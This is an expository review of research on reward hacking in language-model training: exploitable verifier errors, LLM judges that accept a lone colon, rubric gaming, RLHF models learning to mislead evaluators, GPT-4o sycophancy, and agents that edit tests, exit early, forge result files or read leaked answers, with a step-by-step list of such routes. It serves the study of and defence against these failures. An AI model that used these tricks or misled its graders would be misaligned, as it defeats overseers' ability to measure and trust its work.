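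It is less clear whether random errors only slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with random errors, and the loss in accuracy persisted even when more rollouts per prompt greatly increased the compute used. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), according to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, and it left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates. Restoring the limit recovered about 6 points in a short test. Random errors can therefore leave a model worse at the task, but none of these studies found that they taught it a particular way of cheating.

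A developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that makes the reward right on average. For a pass-or-fail checker, it subtracts the false-positive rate from the reward and divides the result by J, which is 1 minus the two error rates. With 20% errors in each direction, a pass becomes worth 1.33 and a failure −0.33, so correct responses average 1 and wrong ones 0. But a hack that always passes would earn 1.33 every time, more than the average correct response. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested this kind of correction against errors that a model can exploit.

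### What systematic errors do

Egashira and colleagues compared fixed and random errors directly. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose this task because they could always compute the true answer and add any errors they chose to the checker. Each run lasted up to 500 steps of 256 rollouts, with four rollouts per problem. The table shows how often the trained models got new problems right.

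| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
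| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

They describe three outcomes besides normal learning. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level. In a plateau, it rises and then settles well below the level that clean training reaches. In a collapse, it eventually falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses. The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

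False negatives did little lasting harm because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at the start it rejected almost everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

With false positives, the reward stops depending on whether the answer is correct. When the checker accepted answers within a fixed distance of the true one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then passed, so all the rollouts in a group had the same reward and GRPO had no signal left to learn from. Because the error rate changed during training, its initial value was a poor predictor of final accuracy. A further experiment halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above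 or only the part below the true answer. The checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, yet the models ended up less accurate, probably because training pushed them toward overestimates or underestimates.

A fixed error also has to be easy to trigger for a model to exploit it. When the checker accepted any response of a certain length, the false-positive rate in most runs stayed below 30% and training was only delayed, because the models had trouble producing exactly that length. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the checker had no error triggered by that word.

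### Why some triggers cause collapse

The "Certainly" and "python" rules were equally lenient, but the models responded to them very differently. Under the "Certainly" rule, they began with "Certainly!" and then mostly did the sum correctly. Under the "python" rule, they wrote something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, which in one example was −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637. Training had reinforced a whole way of responding that came with the word "python", and which led to wrong answers.

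Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They sample responses from the untrained model, calculate each response's advantage as if the checker made no errors, and average this over the responses that contain the trigger. This average is positive if responses with the trigger are correct more often than other responses to the same problems, and negative if they are correct less often.

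They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the runs with OLMo show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
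| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that usually accompanied correct work led to plateaus. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step. The trained model repeated the prompt over and over without ever answering. "Let me verify" also accompanied worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model stopped writing it before training could reinforce it much.

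By this account, a hack such as an early exit should be among the most harmful, since a program that ends before its tests run does not need to be correct. Writing a fake test function next to a real solution, as Qwen3-4B learned to do on LeetCode problems, could do less damage on problems the model can solve. Conditional advantage predicts how much true performance suffers if a trigger spreads, but it leaves out the checker's errors, so it does not measure how strongly the checker rewards the trigger.

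### When the trigger works only some of the time

The most direct test of whether an error must be consistent to be exploited varied how often the checker accepted wrong responses containing the word "python". When it accepted every response with the word, both models collapsed. When it accepted 80% of the wrong responses with the word, training took much longer but did not fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy again fell at first, but began to recover after about step 100 and reached a moderate level. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

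Making the trigger less reliable also reduces the total number of accepted errors, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of reliability from the effect of the number of errors. In the runs with random errors, a checker that accepts half of all wrong answers wrongly accepts about 40% of an untrained model's responses, at least as many as the half-reliable trigger could produce at the start. Qwen still reached 82.2%, so a large number of accepted errors did little harm when they had nothing in common that the model could reproduce.

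The trigger's conditional advantage depends only on which responses are truly correct, so it doesn't change when the checker accepts the trigger less often. Gupta and Joshi therefore can't be right that the 50% result occurred because this advantage was too low.

A better explanation starts from how an update works. Li and colleagues show that if a model had a separate adjustable score for every response to a prompt, an update would change each score in proportion to

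(probability of the response) × (its reward − the average reward)

If the checker accepts an exploit with probability q, the exploit's average reward is q. This suggests that the model will use the exploit more often while q is higher than the model's current average reward, and less often once that average has risen above q.

The rule explains why models don't learn to exploit random errors. With 20% errors in each direction and an honest success rate of 20%, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. Every wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing, which is below average, so training makes all of them less likely. This holds whenever J is positive and the model is sometimes right. But an exploit that always works earns more than the average reward until everything passes.

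The run with the 50% trigger is a harder test of the rule. Honest success began near 0.2, so an exploit that works half the time should have spread at first and declined only after the average reward passed 0.5. Egashira and colleagues report a slight delay in that run but no early spread of the trigger. The rule correctly predicts how the run ended, but it doesn't explain why the exploit didn't spread while it still had the advantage.

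One reason is that the rule gives the direction of a change but not its size. If 5% of responses use a trigger that works half the time, and another 20% are honest and correct, the average reward is 0.225. By the formula above, the update to the correct responses is then about eleven times as large as the update to the exploit, so honest accuracy could well pass 0.5 before the exploit becomes common.

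The 80% run fits the rule better. Clean training ends at an accuracy of around 0.9, so the average reward from honest work passes 0.8 only late in the run, and the exploit has an advantage until then. The model can recover because always using the exploit earns only 0.8 on average, while a correct answer still earns 1. All four rollouts in a group would pass by luck about 41% of the time, so the other 59% of groups contain a difference to learn from. An exploit that always works is easy for training to reinforce, but once the model always uses it, every rollout passes and no group contains a difference, so the reward can't move the model back to honest work.

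Occasional use of a perfect checker had a similar effect. The "python" runs did not collapse with a perfect checker on every second step, but they still collapsed with one on every tenth. In most cases, the models kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The rule has clear exceptions. The checker accepted "let me verify" every time, so the phrase should have spread, but it faded. With the same starting shares of 5% for the exploit and 20% for correct answers, an exploit that always works would get an update only a quarter the size of the one for correct answers, so correct answers should win, but in the "python" runs they lost. The formula ignores the fact that a model doesn't have a separate score for every response. Writing "python" is the same behavior on every problem, so each success makes it more likely on all of them, while the correct answer is different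 each time.

### The same wrong answer on many prompts

Li and colleagues isolated this effect in an even simpler setting. They trained a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters on the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9. It could give only 100 answers, "00" to "99", so they could compute the exact probability of each at every step. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, without changing the number of errors the checker made.

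They measured the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It started at 0.128 because the team had included a small share of the wrong answers in the model's earlier training. At the optimum under a KL penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their original odds, so the fraction would have stayed at 0.128 if training had reached that optimum. Instead it fell to 0.025 when every problem had its own wrong answer, and rose to 0.160 when all the problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

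The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one problem affects its answers to the others. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them. Rejection makes it less likely on all of them, and the effect is stronger the more often the model gives that answer on the problem where it is rejected. In the simplest version of the analysis, a wrong answer spreads if the share of problems where the checker accepts it is higher than the model's current pass rate. This is the same rule as before, with q now the share of problems on which the exploit works.

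When the team gave each problem its own copy of the network, so that nothing was shared, the effect disappeared. The copies kept 95.9% accuracy even when all the problems had the same wrong answer. However, the simple version of the rule predicted the direction of change for individual problems only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A version that also accounted for where the model tends to give the wrong answer was right 70% of the time.

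A second experiment showed why that matters. The team started from a model that gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and changed only which problems accepted it. Training suppressed the answer unless all the problems accepted it, because the ones that rejected it strongly reduced its probability. In the first experiment, when each problem had its own wrong answer, the model started out about six times as likely to give that answer on the problem that accepted it as on any other. The problems that rejected it therefore reduced its probability less.

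The evidence that sharing suppresses narrow errors is stronger than the evidence that it amplifies general ones. The value of 0.160 is an average over ten runs that ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median was 0.11, below the starting level. The outcome also depends heavily on the learning rate, as the changes in hack fraction show:

| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one |
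|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The shared wrong answer did better than the separate ones at every learning rate in the table. Whether it became more common than before training depended on the size of the updates, which is another way optimization pressure can affect the outcome of training and not just its speed. A KL penalty strong enough to hold the hack fraction at its starting level also prevented training from suppressing the separate wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

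The most useful result for repairing a checker comes from comparing two patches to a checker with both kinds of error. One patch removed the single shared wrong answer and the other removed all 64 separate ones, so each fixed 64 combinations of problem and answer. Accuracy was higher with the shared answer removed than with the separate ones removed, by 8 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.001 and by 38 points at 0.003. Counting the checker's errors would not have distinguished the patches, and the reward during training was at least 0.973 with either one. Most of the 8-point difference also appeared in a model without shared weights, so only the 38-point difference is good evidence about sharing.

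### From inserted errors to real checkers

In both sets of experiments, the researchers inserted the errors into checkers for arithmetic. Li and colleagues also taught their model the wrong answers in advance. The triggers were words and numbers, and no model had to find a bug in a test framework. The results explain how a fixed error in a checker can come to dominate training, but the thresholds of 50% and 80% probably depend on the task, the starting success rate and the trigger.

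Real checkers make many errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests for coding problems missed 9% to 18% of wrong solutions, and that checks on logic puzzles missed 44% to 65%. A deterministic test suite gives the same program the same result every time, so its errors are fixed in that narrow sense. But a model can exploit them widely only if the wrong solutions share a feature it can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the stored answer is 10,000 or more. This error is precisely defined but almost useless to a model, because the model has to nearly solve the problem to benefit from it.

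Whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones may also help explain why the blatant hacks of 2025 were mostly in coding. According to the survey, rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones. In the arithmetic experiments, wrongly rejecting answers caused only delays. Test suites for code more often err by accepting wrong programs.

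OpenAI's early exit resembles the shared wrong answer, while a leftover solution file is closer to an error on a single problem. Li and colleagues suggest this difference could explain why training amplifies hacks in some studies but not in others, such as Zhang's study of a leaky test suite. They have not tested the idea on a full-sized language model, and nobody has measured how widely the accepted errors in those studies were shared across tasks.

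## Were human raters and learned reward models harder to exploit?

People rarely approve an answer that openly cheats, which may explain why training on human ratings seldom led to blatant hacks. But people often approve wrong answers that look right, and training on their approval makes such answers more common. Models used in place of human raters can be even easier to fool, and some language-model judges have accepted a single colon as the solution to a mathematics problem.

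### Why people might be harder to exploit

A person grading a program can read all of it, whereas a test suite only records which tests passed. A rater who finds an early exit in place of a fix will mark the program down even if the tests pass. Raters also disagree with each other. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of only 0.63 between two people's verdicts on the same programs. A trick that gets past one rater may therefore fail with the next, and random errors give training little to reinforce.

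Suppose a model solves a coding task on 20% of attempts and writes ordinary wrong programs on nearly all the others. Occasionally it writes a wrong program that looks convincing, or one that exits early. The approval rates below are hypothetical.

| Response | Chance that a person approves | Chance that the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 90% | 100% |
| Ordinary wrong program | 30% | 0% |
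| Convincing wrong program | 65% | 0% |
| Early exit | 5% | 100% |

The average reward is about 0.42 when the person grades and 0.20 when the tests do. As a rough rule, an exploit spreads while it earns more than the average, so training on the person's verdicts favours the convincing program and suppresses the early exit, while training on the tests does the opposite. Both graders can be exploited here, but only the tests reward a hack that a reader would notice.

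The example assumes that a person grades every rollout, and large-scale reinforcement learning almost never works that way.

### Three different graders

InstructGPT used a reward model, trained on a much smaller set of human comparisons, to grade the 256,000 episodes of its reinforcement learning. If its 40 contractors had graded them instead, each would have had 6,400 to grade. Such a reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it.

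A learned reward model removes much of the protection that disagreement among raters offers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers. With enough comparisons, a standard reward model learns to score the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and it adds that bonus every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the shorter answer.

A fixed reward model also can't recognise a new kind of cheating as a person would. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, describes an over-optimized model that wrote "Javascript" over and over. Any rater would have rejected that, but no rater was involved during the optimization. The falling gold scores that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured are likewise evidence about reward models, not people.

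A language model acting as judge is a third kind of grader. It receives written instructions, the response and often a reference answer, and returns a verdict. Developers can use one without collecting human ratings for the task. But the response is part of the judge's input, so wording that has no bearing on correctness can change the verdict.

### What DeepSeek's experience shows

The best-known argument that learned reward models were no harder to exploit is probably DeepSeek's, which it gave for refusing to use neural reward models for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* cites hacking observed in large-scale training, and adds that retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. But the only evidence it publishes is a run in which the helpfulness reward rose as programming performance fell. It includes no similar run with a reward model that grades mathematics. It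 also says only that training on preference rewards for longer than the last 400 of R1's 1,700 second-stage steps "may lead to reward hacking".

That run is also weak evidence about human raters, because the helpfulness model was trained on the judgments of DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and averaged the results. It kept the 66,000 pairs in which the two scores clearly differed, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. These steps reduce random error and two known biases, toward an answer's position and toward its length. Averaging would not reduce any other bias that V3 showed consistently.

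### Rules and models as mathematics checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based answer matchers with language models that do the same job.

The researchers first tested the checkers on a fixed set of responses, treating GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers, often because of their format. This rejection rate was higher for stronger models and harder problems. On a set of general science questions, the rules recognised fewer than 60% of the correct answers, so developers had good reason to want a more flexible checker.

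Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a hybrid checker, in which rules checked each answer and a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked any answers the rules rejected. This raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% with rules alone to 57.3%. The risk is that a response needs to get past only one of the two checkers, so a meaningless answer that fails the rules could still be rewarded if the model accepts it.

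The policy did exploit the small model after they fine-tuned it to be a better checker. On the fixed set, the fine-tuned model recognised 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. In training, however, the reward surged after about 450 iterations, while GPT-4o rated the policy's responses much lower than before. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long gibberish. Its best benchmark score was 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone.

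Fine-tuning may not be the whole reason, because Huang and colleagues also included the original question in the prompts for the fine-tuned checkers, which could have affected their verdicts. Not every trained checker failed. xVerify, a model that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first, accepted empty symbols in only 0.2% of trials, compared with 29.5% for the hacked checker. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify, xVerify's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

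The small model that Huang and colleagues had not fine-tuned accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of trials, nearly as often as the hacked checker, yet the policy trained against it never exploited this. They suggest the policy was not strong enough to find the weakness. The trials also used several strings, so the averages don't show whether any one string worked reliably enough to exploit.

### Judges that accept a colon

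*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the same thing happened by accident. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens as its KL divergence rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these openings even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

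Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such strings on a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted a string as a correct answer to a grade-school mathematics problem. The last column gives each judge's agreement with people on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Solution" | Agreement with people |
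|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 0.88 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 89.2% | 86.5% | 82.2% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 14.7% | 25.4% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 21.1% | 40.1% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |

How often a judge model agreed with people on ordinary answers did not predict how it would grade an answer consisting only of a colon. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than the 7-billion-parameter version did, but it was much easier to exploit. Claude 4 did fairly well on these problems, but on harder ones it accepted a single blank space as an answer 57.7% of the time.

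Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate on the grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge given the question solves it and compares its own solution, instead of the response, with the stored answer. That would also help explain why a more capable judge could do worse. On general reasoning questions, though, leaving out the question only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%.

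The prompt may also explain a large disagreement between the two studies. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B too, and found that it accepted empty symbols in only 0.4% of trials. A judge's error rate evidently depends on its instructions and the data as well as the model, so a developer has to test the exact combination used in training.

Master-RM-7B, in the last row of the table, is Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge. They cut 20,000 solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the judge's training data. None of the ten test strings was among the fragments, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. The team leaves open whether it would also resist other cues, such as a closing remark that the answer has been verified.

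These hacks are as blatant as `exit(0)`. Anyone who read "Solution" with nothing after it would know that the model had not solved the problem. Using people's judgments to build a learned grader is therefore not enough to prevent blatant hacking.

### Grading with a rubric

Many tasks have no reference answer. For these, developers increasingly write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

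Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

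This was hard to predict from the weak judge's errors before training. On the starting model's responses, the judge had wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria. Some of the later rise may be noise, because once a policy stops improving, a larger share of its new credits will come from the judge changing its verdict by chance. But results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also suggest a real decline. The model trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each condition only once.

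Most of the exploited errors were subtle. In about a third of cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In another third, the judge credited a point the response had not stated. The rest were loose matches, such as a response on the right topic that never made the required claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions, so these weaknesses may be common to rubric grading.

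A better judge could not fix flaws in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the model trained with the strong judge against the untrained model on medical questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it was not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

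The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Rubric writers can list what a good answer should include far more easily than everything that might spoil it. The resulting padding is a fault people associate with RLHF, but here it came from a list of criteria and a language model, with no human ratings of the responses.

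Follow-up work is trying to separate these effects. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to study which ones a policy discovers and which it can exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out criteria at random during training, so that a policy can't earn a reward from the same exploitable criterion every time.

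### What human approval rewarded

Wen and colleagues measured how training models on human approval affects people's judgments of their outputs. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge outputs from before and after training. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts.

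| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

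The share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained model invented statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its choice, and kept its arguments consistent where the earlier model had contradicted itself. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

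In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's. The evaluator caught the mistake in the original model's program because its structure was clear. But the trained model's program used nested loops that were hard to follow, and it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow.

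In the last row of the table, a program supplied the reward, so this isn't RLHF in the usual sense. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts. In effect, the team trained the model against a weak checker, and the model learned to write programs that also got past tests not used in training.

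Models rewarded for true correctness instead got more answers right and misled people far less often. The tasks and starting models were the same, so this is good evidence that the flawed reward caused most of the extra deception. Other human rating schemes might not lead to as much deception, since evaluators with more time or expertise might catch more of it.

A much larger episode followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Lambert dates the release to April 25 and the rollback to April 28. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

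OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward and other changes, including ones to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI believed each change might have contributed, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. According to Lambert, the update looked good on offline benchmarks and users in a trial preferred it, but expert testers felt something was off. No test before release measured sycophancy.

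The flattery was obvious, which complicates the idea that people mark down whatever faults they can see. The person clicking the thumbs-up was often the person being praised. Similarly, a special chat version of Meta's Llama 4 that wrote long, emoji-filled answers reached second place that month on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The version Meta released ranked far lower. People mark down faults that they both notice and dislike, so answers with obvious faults can still get high ratings if people don't mind those faults.

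### Does the grader decide how visible hacks are?

If people catch open cheating but miss persuasive errors, changing the grader might affect how visible hacks are more than how many there are. Published cases broadly fit this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) places flattery and padding mainly under preference training, manipulation of judges under learned graders, and rewritten tests under agentic coding. But these cases come from different models and tasks, so they cannot show that the grader caused the differences in hacks.

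Nobody seems to have trained the same model on the same tasks with human raters and with an automatic checker, then compared the number of hacks. The available error rates give no reason to think people would do better. Even before training, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 30% to 47% of wrong outputs, while the public tests for coding problems described earlier missed 9% to 18% of wrong solutions. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but people clearly make plenty of errors that training could exploit.

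The filter also works only when a person reads the outputs. Reward models and judges have given high scores to repeated words, lone brackets and empty openings, all of which a person would have rejected. In ordinary RLHF, people can catch a new hack like these only if the developer collects fresh ratings or someone reads the outputs before release. Wen and colleagues point out that developers can usually spot a failing model by checking a few examples. A developer who found a model writing gibberish would not have released it, so RLHF may have produced more blatant hacks than the public saw.

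Automatic tests can also filter out cheating that a human reader would object to, as long as the cheating doesn't satisfy the tests. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a manual review of 700 programs written by a model trained with test-based rewards. Sixty contained an obvious hack, nearly always hard-coded answers to sample cases that the model had memorised. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the one that passed also contained a correct general solution.

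Wen and colleagues' programming experiment fits a simple contrast between people and programs least well. A program gave the reward, yet the faults they describe were subtle enough to mislead students who were running their own tests. Their model could only submit a solution, and an early exit would presumably have failed because it wouldn't have produced the expected output. Automatic grading therefore leads to blatant hacks only if the checker accepts an obvious trick and the model can carry it out.

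## Does access to files, tests and tools cause hacking?

Access to files and tools mainly gives a model more ways to earn the reward without doing the task, and some of them work on almost any task. Access is neither necessary nor sufficient for reward hacking, because models that could only write an answer have also learned to cheat, and some models with plenty of access hardly ever do.

### What the model can reach

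A model that only writes an answer can exploit whatever the checker doesn't check. If the checker reads only the last line of a solution, the rest can be nonsense. An agent with access to the grading environment may not need such a gap. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) lists what such an agent may be able to reach: the tests, the tools behind them, the files the tests read and the reports that record the results. The agent could therefore rewrite a test, replace the file of expected answers or forge a report of passing tests.

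Write access can also make a hack work on more tasks. A gap in a checker may exist on only a few tasks, but an agent that can overwrite the test script can create the same gap on every task, which makes the hack easier for training to reinforce.

On coding tasks, even a model without tools may be able to interfere with the checker, because the checker has to run the model's code. Qwen3-4B replaced its test function this way, and two of the three hacks from Anthropic's production training also need only submitted code.

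### One coding episode, step by step

Suppose an agent has to repair a function that parses dates, and that it works inside a full software project. It could earn the reward without solving the problem at each of these points:

1. If the agent's copy of the project still contains commits (saved versions) from after the fix, the agent can look up the fix. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on training agents, describes models doing this during training.
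2. The agent looks around its workspace and may find the expected outputs. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, keeps some of the test cases in the same folder as the solution, so a submitted program can simply read its answers from that file.
3. If the agent has internet access, it can download the corrected source file. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, includes this among the hacks found in its repair tasks.
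4. The agent writes its code. It can return the right dates for the tested inputs and ignore all others.
5. The agent runs the tests and one fails. It can change the expected date or delete the test.
6. The agent submits its work and the grader runs the tests. An early exit may count as a pass. If the grader trusts a results file in the workspace, the agent can write that file itself.

Changing a test or forging a results file requires permission to write files. Looking up the fix requires only permission to read, and an early exit requires only that the grader run the agent's code. Making the tests read-only therefore blocks only some of these hacks. Copying the fix leaves the project with working code, but it still counts as a hack because the reward was meant to measure whether the model could work out the repair.

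Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, used scripted attacks on machine learning tasks to test defences separately. Protecting the scoring code stopped every attempt to alter the score but left the held-out test data exposed. Blocking access to the test data protected it but left the score open to alteration. Only the two defences together stopped both kinds of attack.

They also ran two small language models without a script. When the models could edit the scoring code, they tampered with it in 50% of episodes. When it was locked, they never succeeded, which was guaranteed because the score came from a copy outside the agent's reach. The 50% rate is hard to interpret. Both models had exactly that rate, and each ran in two agent set-ups, so perhaps they always edited the scoring file in one set-up and never in the other.

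### Early evidence from simulated environments

Before language models commonly worked as agents, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied how an agent's abilities affect hacking. They trained small networks in four simulated environments with nine flawed rewards. They varied network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

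With five of the nine rewards, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those the decline was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. This kept highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck. In an Atari game, the true reward rose at first but fell with longer training.

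Pan and colleagues varied the action space by rounding the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. With finer steps, the measured reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. This is only a distant precedent for giving a model a file system, because more precise control of a car doesn't let an agent change how its reward is calculated, and the sudden shifts came from larger networks rather than finer actions. Hacking also occurred with a small action space. In the Atari game, which has only 18 possible actions, some agents found a simulator bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting and collect a high reward.

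### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, varied access to the tests directly. They altered the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct count is 2 but the altered test expects 3. They told models to follow the specification and to stop if they found a faulty test, so any model that passed had violated its instructions.

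The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, and 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. Each comes in two versions. The first changes a single expected value in the tests, and the second adds a test that contradicts an existing one. When GPT-5 could edit the tests on the SWE-bench tasks, it cheated 76% of the time in the first version and 54% in the second.

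| Access to the tests | Cheating on altered SWE-bench tasks | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Editable | With contradictory tests: GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% | Normal |
| Read-only | Models can no longer pass by editing tests, but other methods still work | About normal |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

Making tests read-only helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing them. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. GPT-5 wrote a class that compared equal to any string, so one value could match two different expected answers. Other models wrote code that recognised the test's inputs or counted calls to a function so that the function could return a different answer the second time.

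The near-zero rate with hidden tests is weaker evidence about the effect of access than it seems. To pass an altered test, a model has to produce one particular wrong answer, which it can hardly guess without seeing the test. But an early exit works whatever the tests contain, so hiding them wouldn't necessarily stop that hack.

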